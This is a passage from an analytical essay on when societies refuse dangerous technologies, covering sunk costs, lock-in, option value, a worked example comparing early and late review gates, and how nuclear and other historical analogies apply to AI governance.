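The two versions differ in more than the money spent, because a nearly finished plane is also closer to being useful. Arkes and Blumer avoided that problem in an experiment with real money. They sold season tickets to a university theatre, charging some buyers the full price of $15 and giving others, chosen at random, a discount. Over the first five plays, people who had paid in full used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 for the others. The difference passed only a lenient statistical test, and it disappeared over the last five plays. If the effect of sunk costs does fade like this, waiting may make a project easier to abandon. Zwentendorf's owners gave up their idle station seven years after the referendum.

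Commitment may also distort how people read the evidence. Students whose imaginary company had already spent heavily on the plane put its chance of financial success at 41 per cent, while those whose company had spent nothing put it at 34 per cent. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether people continued because they were optimistic or became optimistic to justify continuing. Either way, a manager who has worked on a project for years may sincerely overrate its prospects.

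Arkes and Blumer explain the reluctance to stop partly by how people feel about losses. Each further dollar lost hurts less, so somebody who is already billions down hardly notices another few million. People also particularly dislike losses that are certain, and stopping a project makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance, however poor, of recovering the money. Stopping also means admitting that the money was wasted.

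Persisting may also bring a social reward. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 people and found that others trust a decision maker more for sticking with a failing course. A politician who refuses to cancel a bad project might therefore be protecting their reputation.

If reluctance to admit waste is important, leaders who inherit a project should find it easier to stop than those who began it. Nixon, de Klerk and Cuomo fit this pattern, since all three had inherited what they gave up. But this is weak evidence, because a project old enough for a late refusal has usually outlived the career of whoever began it. DuPont is also an exception, since it gave up a product that it had itself sold for decades.

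### Interests and legal rights

Some people create commitment on purpose. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building power stations before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, he said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and he assumed that nobody in their right mind would stop the industry then. He understood the strategy well, but Zwentendorf and Shoreham suggest that he was too confident it would protect individual stations.

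The people who depend on a project make it harder to stop than the physical construction does. Once a project goes ahead, its lenders, workers and suppliers, and the towns that rely on its taxes, would each lose a great deal if it stopped. The people it endangers are usually more numerous, but each has less at stake, so they find it harder to organise. Some of the project's supporters also acquire rights that a court will enforce, as Germany's reactor owners did when the state promised them production quotas.

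Officials have a reason to be too cautious before approval, as critics of the drug lag argued. Korzekwa's summary for AI Impacts, now titled *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, makes the same point about regulators in general. Once a technology is in use, a regulator who stops it has to face identifiable people who have lost jobs or money. The same official could therefore be too strict before approval and too lenient after it, even if the evidence hasn't changed.

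### Lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how an early lead can become permanent in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He imagined buyers arriving one at a time, in random order, and choosing between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but each technology also becomes more attractive as more people use it, for instance because more mechanics learn to repair it. A buyer who naturally prefers A compares

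a + r·n(A) with b + r·n(B)

where a and b are what the two technologies are worth to that buyer on their own, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier users, and r is the benefit that each earlier user adds. The buyer abandons A for B when

n(B) − n(A) > (a − b) / r

Suppose A is worth 10 more than B to one buyer, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value. The buyer will choose B once B leads A by more than 10 users. Because buyers arrive in random order, one technology eventually gets far enough ahead that every later buyer chooses it. That technology may have won because many of the early buyers happened to prefer it.

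The same arithmetic shows why leaving is hard. If A leads by 1,000 users, somebody who prefers B by 10 would still lose 990 by switching alone. If everybody switched together, that person would gain 10, because the benefits of numbers would move too. The total loss from a rule that moves a whole market at once can therefore be much smaller than the sum of what each user would lose by switching alone. This helps explain why giving up CFCs was cheaper than industry had expected.

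Producers can also create increasing returns by learning. AI Impacts notes that the cost of a technology usually falls by a constant fraction each time its total output doubles, as it has for solar and wind power. If that fraction were a fifth, five doublings would cut the cost to about a third of its original level. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. Companies then built fewer stations because of regulation and public opposition, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply and safely. A partial refusal can thus keep a technology too expensive to compete, and supporters of the refusal may then cite the expense as a reason to refuse the technology.

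Lock-in is rarely complete. Clancy, who writes about innovation research, describes early leads that arise by accident and then reinforce themselves, but he also sets out limits. Human inventors can survey alternatives far better than biological evolution can, and they may reach the same useful discoveries by several routes. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, are an example. Maas's essay on Verfassungsblog suggests that early investment in computers suited to other methods may have delayed them by decades, but Maas added in an online comment that this "was not a permanent lockin really".

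### Physical stocks and knowledge

Giving up a dangerous technology still leaves the existing material to deal with, as the American army found with its chemical munitions. The worst case is material that has already escaped, such as the CFCs in the stratosphere.

Knowledge is even harder to withdraw, because people can copy it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz discusses Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that even with equally strict security, AI researchers could not keep their main ideas from rivals for long. A government that refused a technology after learning how to make it would have to assume that others could soon learn too.

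But not everyone can use a published idea. Heninger argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that of the ten or so countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and France developed them independently. That count is debatable, since some of France's scientists had worked on the wartime atomic programme. He also thinks India, Pakistan and North Korea have weapons similar to American and Soviet ones of the 1940s and 1950s. Advanced work needs laboratories, money and skilled people in one place, and such clusters are hard to rebuild once regulation breaks them up. If that is right, stopping the most advanced work can still be worthwhile after the basic method has spread.

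### When late refusal was cheap

A ready substitute matters most to users, as it did with thalidomide and aerosols. But a substitute does not guarantee that anyone will stop. Refiners kept adding lead to petrol even though alcohol also prevented knock.

Refusal is also easier when there are few producers, as with CFCs, but a small group of producers can organise against it more easily too. Ethyl fought for decades to keep selling lead, while DuPont, which could sell the substitutes for CFCs, eventually stopped resisting. Whether producers have something else to sell seems to matter at least as much as how many of them there are.

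South Africa's bombs and America's biological weapons were easy to give up because there were few of them and hardly anyone still valued them. These cases don't show that states readily give up weapons they consider essential.

### The price of refusing early

An early refusal leaves less to dismantle, but it can have major downsides. Denmark went on burning coal, and American officials suspended tuberculosis research that was unlikely to cause a pandemic. AI Impacts has studied three technologies that people held back despite large expected benefits: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

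Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Opponents say nobody has shown that it is safe, and they could be right to oppose full deployment. But their opposition has also prevented small experiments that might show whether it is safe, and therefore whether refusing it is justified.

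In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. It estimates that this would have saved many thousands of lives in its summary, and 100,000 to a million in its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. As the gap between these figures shows, forgone benefits can only be estimated roughly, whereas an army can add up what it paid to destroy a stockpile.

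Early refusals based on custom can also end suddenly. Climate scientists avoided writing about geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo. The number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years. Small scientific communities can easily hold back a technology because their members follow a few respected people, but one of those people can also end the restraint.

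### How far the cases can support a general rule

Seventeen cases are too few for a reliable average, and they are not a random sample. They include four decisions about nuclear power and none about cars, guns or pesticides. The cost figures are not comparable either, since some are in 1970s schillings and others are in dollars spread over decades. The exit cost at Zwentendorf includes years of maintenance that the owners chose to pay for, while no published figure covers OpenAI's lost launch.

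Historians have also paid more attention to how technologies begin than to how they end. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies of abandoned and declining technologies, calls this an innovation bias. It is therefore easier to find out who invented a product than what it cost to get rid of it.

Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. In one, Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. By Maas's count, states have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He concludes that people have held back from strategically useful technologies more often than a calculation of their interests would predict.

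However, many of the 160 cases do not involve people rejecting a technology because it was dangerous. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are an obvious alternative explanation. He acknowledges that many cases need further study and that his ratings of their relevance to AI are subjective.

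Maas's survey is good evidence that refusal is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how common refusal is, because it lists cases of restraint and leaves out the technologies that people considered refusing and then built. Heninger, who is optimistic about bans, accepts that most technologies never face one.

AI Impacts examined far fewer cases in more depth. Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation is that the companies involved may not have been able to collect the benefits they passed up. Cheap nuclear electricity, for example, might save a country thousands of lives a year, but the company that builds a reactor cannot charge people for cleaner air, so this benefit gives it little incentive to build. Korzekwa adds that his wording is more confident than his beliefs. AI Impacts lists CFCs only as a plausible case that it has yet to investigate.

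The missing records distort the comparison between early and late refusal. An engineer can quietly drop a dangerous idea with almost no difficulty and leave no file, so the known cases probably make early refusal look harder to carry out than it usually is. The known cases also leave out most of the benefits that early refusal gives up, because nobody knows what the abandoned ideas would have been worth.

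### Do only the hardest cases come late?

Late refusals could look expensive even if delay added nothing to their cost. For example, nine dangerous technologies might cost $1 million each to stop, and a tenth, which has powerful backers, might cost $100 million, no matter when governments act. If governments stop the nine at once and put off the tenth for thirty years, each early refusal costs $1 million and the late one costs $100 million, but the delay did not cause the difference.

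Governments probably find it easy to stop a technology that has few supporters, so the ones refused late tend to be profitable, useful or important to an army. Some of the opposition to a late refusal would therefore have existed from the start. General Motors and Standard Oil, for example, were already powerful when leaded petrol went on sale.

Following one technology over time removes much of this problem. Thalidomide was the same drug in every country, and countries that sold it before stopping faced little extra cost in stopping but far more harm. The cost of destroying chemical weapons arose because the munitions had been filled, so it is not evidence that the weapons were inherently hard to refuse. The expected cost of eliminating CFCs fell as companies developed substitutes. Delay therefore increases some burdens, especially harm and the cost of disposal, but it can reduce others.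 It is much less certain how far delay strengthens political resistance.

The table is also biased in the opposite direction, because historians can study late refusals only where stopping turned out to be bearable. The most entrenched technologies are absent because nobody has refused them. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, yet no country has given up cars. If some had, the average cost of late refusal would look far higher.

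### How far the analogies carry over to AI

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has drawn the most research. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to recommend policies for AI. Their main justification for the comparison is that both technologies have peaceful and military uses, strategic importance and the potential for global harm.

The differences are large. AI is software that people can copy, and it has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead its development, while governments controlled the early work on the bomb. No event like Hiroshima has persuaded nearly everyone of AI's danger. Some researchers compare computer chips with uranium because inspectors might track both, but they note that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation. They also find no nuclear equivalent of a company publishing a trained model that anyone can then run.

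Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because people can learn from it without copying nuclear policy. It supplies concepts such as nuclear deterrence. One proposal adapts this idea, suggesting that rival states could discourage each other from racing to build superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The comparison also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and a treaty that froze one country's advantage in AI might fail for the same reason. But because governments once discussed such a plan, equally ambitious ideas about AI are easier to take seriously.

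This is a reasonable defence, but it sets a low standard. A warning from a single failure does not show what would succeed, and some of the works Hatz reviews admit that nuclear history is one case that cannot be rerun. Her method also favours the analogy, because she included only works that drew recommendations for AI from nuclear history, which would tend to exclude anyone who thought the comparison pointless.

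Other comparisons have similar limits. AI Impacts expects social norms to matter for AI as they did for reactors and medical trials, because few companies will openly defy a rule that their peers respect. It doubts that scientists could make AI research taboo, as they did with geoengineering, because so many people already have careers in the field. Enforcement could also be harder than it is for nuclear power, because an inspector can easily recognise a half-built power station but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a powerful model from one that is updating a search engine.

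Maas finds that past restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to build, had no profitable intermediate uses, belonged to a single institution or repelled the public. He judged in August 2022 that these features were weak or absent in AI. ChatGPT came out three months later, and the profits from AI's intermediate uses have since grown much larger. Heninger answers that AI has another feature that makes restraint easier, because only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain. He also notes that most of the successful worldwide pauses he knows of have lasted about fifty years, so history offers little evidence about whether anyone could sustain one for centuries.

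The cases may be least informative about how complete a refusal must be. Most past dangers grew with the amount of a technology in use, so a rule that stopped nine reactors out of ten would have prevented most of the nuclear waste. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even a refusal as effective as the best ones in the table, which had a few violators and late compliers, would not be enough.

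## Where to place a gate: early guesses, late knowledge and obedience

People who wait to decide about a technology usually learn more about its dangers but often find it harder to stop. Anyone placing a gate has to weigh this tradeoff. Economists have studied part of the problem since 1974, when two papers worked out the value of keeping a choice open.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop land or preserve it. Development is irreversible, but an owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year. If the owner will know more by then about what the land is worth in its natural state, preserving it now has an extra benefit. They called this benefit quasi-option value, which others often shorten to *option value*.

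OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that farmers might clear. If the owner waits and then preserves the forest, the total benefit is 320 if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it doesn't. If the owner waits and then clears it, the benefit is 140 in both cases. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. An owner who had to settle next year's choice today would preserve the forest, for an average of 190. An owner who could wait for the answer would preserve a valuable forest and clear the other kind, for an average of 230. The option value is the difference:

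E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]) = 230 − 190 = 40

Here P is the benefit of waiting and then preserving, D is the benefit of waiting and then clearing, and E is the average over the possible cases. The result is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always stick to the original plan. Clearing the forest today therefore makes sense only if it brings more than 230, not just more than 190.

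Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a planned ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with average values take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that he had used this shortcut. He also shows that the same formula covers a firm deciding whether to build a factory now or wait to see how prices move.

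Waiting has option value only if the owner will learn something and will still be free to act on it. A review therefore adds only delay and expense unless it produces new evidence and its decision is binding.

The argument has other limits. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay reduces benefits and can mean losing an opportunity altogether. The OECD notes that postponing action on climate change might avoid spending that can't be recovered, but it allows irreversible warming to build up. It also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary benefits right. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty may not justify holding back if people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in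 another.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to compare early and late gates. A technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Using it brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous. Refusing it brings a loss of 5 at an early gate and 150 at a late one.

The early test catches 60 per cent of dangerous technologies but wrongly stops 20 per cent of safe ones. The late test catches 90 per cent and wrongly stops 5 per cent. The two tests' errors are independent, so the late test also catches 90 per cent of the dangerous technologies that the early test misses.

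It is easiest to follow the arithmetic by imagining 1,000 such technologies, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe.

| Arrangement | Safe ones in use | Dangerous ones in use | Stopped early | Stopped late | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | −120 |
| Early gate alone | 640 | 80 | 280 | 0 | −17.4 |
| Late gate alone | 760 | 20 | 0 | 220 | 23 |
| Both gates | 608 | 8 | 280 | 104 | 35.8 |
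| Late gate alone, half obeyed | 780 | 110 | 0 | 110 | −48.5 |
| Both gates, late one half obeyed | 624 | 44 | 280 | 52 | 9.2 |

With the late gate alone, the 760 safe technologies add 76,000, the 20 dangerous ones subtract 20,000, and stopping 220 at 150 each subtracts 33,000. The total is 23,000, or 23 per technology. With both gates, the total is 60,800 − 8,000 − (280 × 5) − (104 × 150) = 35,800.

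The late gate is better than the early one if people obey it, even though refusing a technology late costs thirty times as much. The late gate lets through 20 dangerous technologies instead of 80, and each one that gets through costs 1,000.

The last two rows assume that commitment has weakened the late gate, so that decision makers obey only half of its verdicts to stop. The late gate alone then lets through another 90 dangerous technologies, and its average value falls to −48.5, below the −17.4 of the early gate alone. In general, if decision makers obey a share q of the late verdicts to stop, the late gate alone is worth −120 + 143q, which exceeds −17.4 only if q is above about 72 per cent.

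Overruling the late gate would be a bad decision in this example. Of the 220 technologies it stops, 180 are dangerous, so using one loses 800 on average, whereas refusing it loses 150. The power station was different because, once it was built, switching it on was the right choice despite some danger. People would overrule this gate because they misread the evidence, or because they would enjoy the benefits while somebody else suffered the harm.

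A country could also refuse all 1,000 technologies at the start, at a loss of 5 each. This is better than using the early gate alone, because one in nine of the technologies that pass it is dangerous. The late gate alone beats blanket refusal only if decision makers obey at least 80 per cent of its verdicts to stop. With both gates, 23 per cent is enough. Even a mediocre early test therefore makes the outcome depend much less on whether people obey later.

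### Which inputs matter

The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the early gate alone to do as well as the late gate alone.

| Input | In the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Late verdicts to stop that decision makers obey | 100% | 72% |
| Dangerous technologies that the early test catches | 60% | 80% |
| Cost of refusing late | 150 | 334 |
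| Loss from using a dangerous technology | 1,000 | 327 |
| Share of that loss suffered before the late verdict | None | 22% |

The last row matters because the example assumes that the late test comes before anyone is hurt. That can be true of a finished reactor or an unreleased AI model, but it was not true of thalidomide in West Germany, where doctors learned about the birth defects from the babies who had them.

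The probability of danger makes less difference. If it were 10 per cent instead of 20, the late gate would need about 63 per cent obedience to beat the early one, and if it were 50 per cent, about 77 per cent. Whether the two tests err independently matters more. If the early test also missed every danger that the late test missed, the value of having both gates would fall from 35.8 to 25.6, barely more than the late gate alone. A second review by people with the same training and blind spots may therefore add little to the first.

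Nobody has measured how often decision makers obey late verdicts, and lists of past refusals leave out the verdicts that people ignored. The scientists who opposed using the atomic bomb in 1945, and those who wanted to postpone the hydrogen bomb test in 1952, had strong arguments, but officials overruled them. Late reviewers may well be better informed, but their knowledge may not change what happens unless something protects their verdicts.

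### What makes a gate hold

People are more likely to obey a gate if its criteria are set before the project begins, when nobody yet knows whom those criteria will inconvenience. At Shoreham, the federal regulator added an evacuation-planning requirement when the reactor was nearly complete and weakened it eight years later, so each side could reasonably feel that the rules had changed against it.

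It also matters who writes the criteria. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments in which senior executives deciding whether to drop a failing new product were strongly biased towards continuing. The bias shrank little when they had better information, or when they committed at launch to a stopping rule they had written themselves. Project leaders may write a rule that is too easy to satisfy. They may also keep the power to change it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

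Whoever decides at a gate should also have no stake in the project. Some of the best evidence comes from Indian banks whose chief executives had to retire at a fixed age, so changes of leader were unrelated to the bank's performance. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* found that incoming chief executives set aside more money for loans likely to go bad and lent less.

*Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending* (2025) uses a similar accident of timing. After the global financial crisis, the regulator let banks restructure loans without classing them as bad, and 11 of 27 state-controlled banks had changed their chief executive during the crisis because of the age rule. *Lending in a crisis*, an article from the Indian School of Business, explains why new chief executives might behave differently. Those who had been in charge before the crisis could protect their reputations by keeping insolvent borrowers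 afloat. New ones knew the loans would eventually fail during their time in office, so they were more likely to cut the borrowers off.

This supports the idea that a fresh decision maker finds it easier to stop, but a new chief executive also has a motive to declare heavy losses at once, because doing so lets them blame a predecessor and show better results later. A gate could be similarly biased towards stopping if the people deciding earned credit only for refusing.

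A gate also holds better if refusal is the default, as it has been for new American drugs since 1962. For most research and technology, the default is permission. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes regulators as presuming that work may proceed unless someone establishes a compelling public interest against it. Under that presumption, a reviewer has to win an argument to stop a project, and then somebody with authority has to act.

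Funders can strengthen a gate by releasing money in stages. If a project has only enough money to reach the next gate, its managers cannot build the whole plant before the reviewers decide. A refusal also wastes less money. In the worked example, halving the cost of a late refusal to 75 would raise the value of the late gate alone from 23 to 39.5, even if people were no more willing to obey it. They probably would be more willing, because fewer jobs and reputations would depend on the project.

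Dividing a project into stages does not remove the temptation to continue it. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone had managers decide at each stage of an imaginary project whether to go on. They suspected that excitement about a really new product makes managers reluctant to stop it even when the evidence clearly shows that it is failing. Staged funding works best when the money stops automatically and someone outside the project has to restart it.

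Some technologies do not divide neatly into stages. A half-built power station produces no electricity, so whenever its builders ask for more money, they can truthfully say that finishing it is the only way to get any return. But an AI developer can save a partly trained model and test it before paying for more training.

### Keeping technologies correctable

Collingridge (1980) thought society should choose technologies that it could still control after they had spread. He did not think better forecasts would solve his dilemma. He drew on Karl Popper's view that people learn by finding their errors. If mistakes are unavoidable, the sensible aim is to notice them quickly and correct them easily.

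As Genus and Stirling explain, Collingridge distinguished several qualities that make mistakes easier to correct. A decision is *corrigible* if people can easily fix its errors. It is *controllable* if they can redirect the technology effectively, in good time and at low cost. A technology is *insensitive to error* if people can discover and fix a mistake early enough that it makes little difference to the final result.

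Collingridge advised against any decision that people could not take in small steps. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, and several competing technologies over dependence on one. Small units often cost more to run, but he accepted the extra cost in exchange for flexibility, much as the owner of the forest gives up a year's crops to keep a choice open. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

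He also wanted debate to continue after a technology was established, and thought the affected groups should share power, each with a veto. One obstacle he described is that a few experts can dominate a research field, which is sometimes called the "Kehoe problem" after Ethyl's medical director.

Genus and Stirling argue that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies. They value Collingridge's emphasis on openness, flexibility and reversibility, but note that he did not say how to decide who is affected, or how people with little power could make their views count. They add that small steps may be too slow for an urgent problem such as climate change.

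Small steps also fail if the first step is the dangerous one, as it could be with mirror bacteria. Where trials are safe, correctability is the better aim, because it makes late refusal easier and therefore more likely.

Collingridge would probably have disliked the worked example, because he criticised methods that turn ignorance into a single probability and so make a guess look like knowledge. This is a fair objection to using such a calculation to approve a particular project, since nobody can measure a 20 per cent chance that a new technology is dangerous. It is a weaker objection to using one to find out which assumptions matter, especially when the main conclusion holds over a wide range of probabilities.

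### Parson's ways round the dilemma

Edward Parson, the law professor who wrote *Social Control of Technological Risks*, thinks the dilemma is real but varies greatly between technologies. He argues that regulators need both knowledge and control, and do best when at least one is strong. For instance, they know a lot about familiar pollutants. In the worked example, that would mean an early test that catches well over 60 per cent of dangers.

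In civil aviation and nuclear power, accidents are rare and hard to predict, but control is strong. A few competent organisations run the equipment and build in several layers of protection because everyone agrees that a disaster would be terrible. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. Parson counts its operation as a success, but says that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain serious risks.

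Scientific research can be easier to control than industry, as the recombinant DNA pause showed. Parson adds the case of particle accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN. A few physicists feared that collisions might start a process that would destroy the Earth. Experts assessed the danger before the machines were finished, so nobody had to halt experiments, and the work then went ahead. Parson hesitates to call this a success, because if nobody could estimate the risk, the assessment may have been little more than a ritual, and humanity may just have been lucky.

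He expects more trouble from three other kinds of risk. The first works through a mechanism nobody has recognised before, as CFCs did. The second depends on how people choose to use a versatile technology, such as the smartphone. The third comes from loosely defined fields, where a single name covers very different activities, and he includes AI and synthetic biology among them. A rule for such a field may cover harmless work and miss dangerous work, or researchers may get round it with a small change of method.

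His first remedy is to let risk assessors consider dangers that science has not yet established, including ways people might want to misuse an invention. They would still have to state how uncertain they were. His second is to impose some controls early, before anyone knows exactly which controls are right, and make them easy to tighten, relax or redirect. He would also give technical bodies more power to decide what the rules cover, because legislatures react too slowly.

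Parson's example is a gene-editing kit that amateurs could buy for about $200. Once thousands of people have such kits at home, a government can do little about them, so any control has to come earlier, during research and development.

He acknowledges that his remedies would give unelected experts more power and leave companies less certain of their legal rights. The American pause on pathogen research that began in 2025 shows another risk. An early control with no working way to revise it has most of the drawbacks of his proposal and few of the benefits.

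### The case against early gates

An early gate stops good technologies as well as bad ones. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. In the worked example, the early gate wrongly stops 160 safe technologies out of 1,000. Their total benefits would have been 16,000, a substantial loss but much less than the harm the gate prevents.

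The result changes if safe technologies are worth more. If everyone obeys the late gate, adding an early gate does net harm once the benefit of a safe technology rises from 100 to more than about 184. If decision makers obey only half of the late verdicts to stop, the early gate is worth having until the benefit reaches about 470. The objection is therefore strongest for very useful technologies that people would give up later if they proved dangerous. It is also strong where little is lost by refusing late. If that loss were less than about 40, a late gate that everyone obeyed would do better on its own.

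A refusal at an early gate need not be final. An applicant who can return with better evidence loses time but not the whole benefit, as happened with most recombinant DNA work. But someone must be able to collect that evidence while the refusal lasts. A gate that forbids even safe experiments can make a temporary refusal permanent. Opposition to geoengineering has sometimes blocked such experiments.

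Early gates can also entrench established companies. A large firm can spread the cost of an application over many products and can lobby the people who write the criteria, while a new firm may run out of money as it waits. Older products often escape the test. Coal stations, for example, kept running while regulators scrutinized nuclear power much more closely.

However, leaving out the gate would not necessarily help newcomers. Genus and Stirling complain that European innovation policymakers tend to start with whatever powerful organisations are already developing and then look for problems it might solve. A small firm can struggle against this favouritism even when there is no safety review.

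Regulators can reduce the advantage to established companies by exempting projects too small to do much damage, publishing their criteria and deadlines, and paying for some of the tests. They can also review existing products by the same standard as new ones, though this would be the hardest measure to carry out because it means asking for late refusals from the companies best able to resist them.
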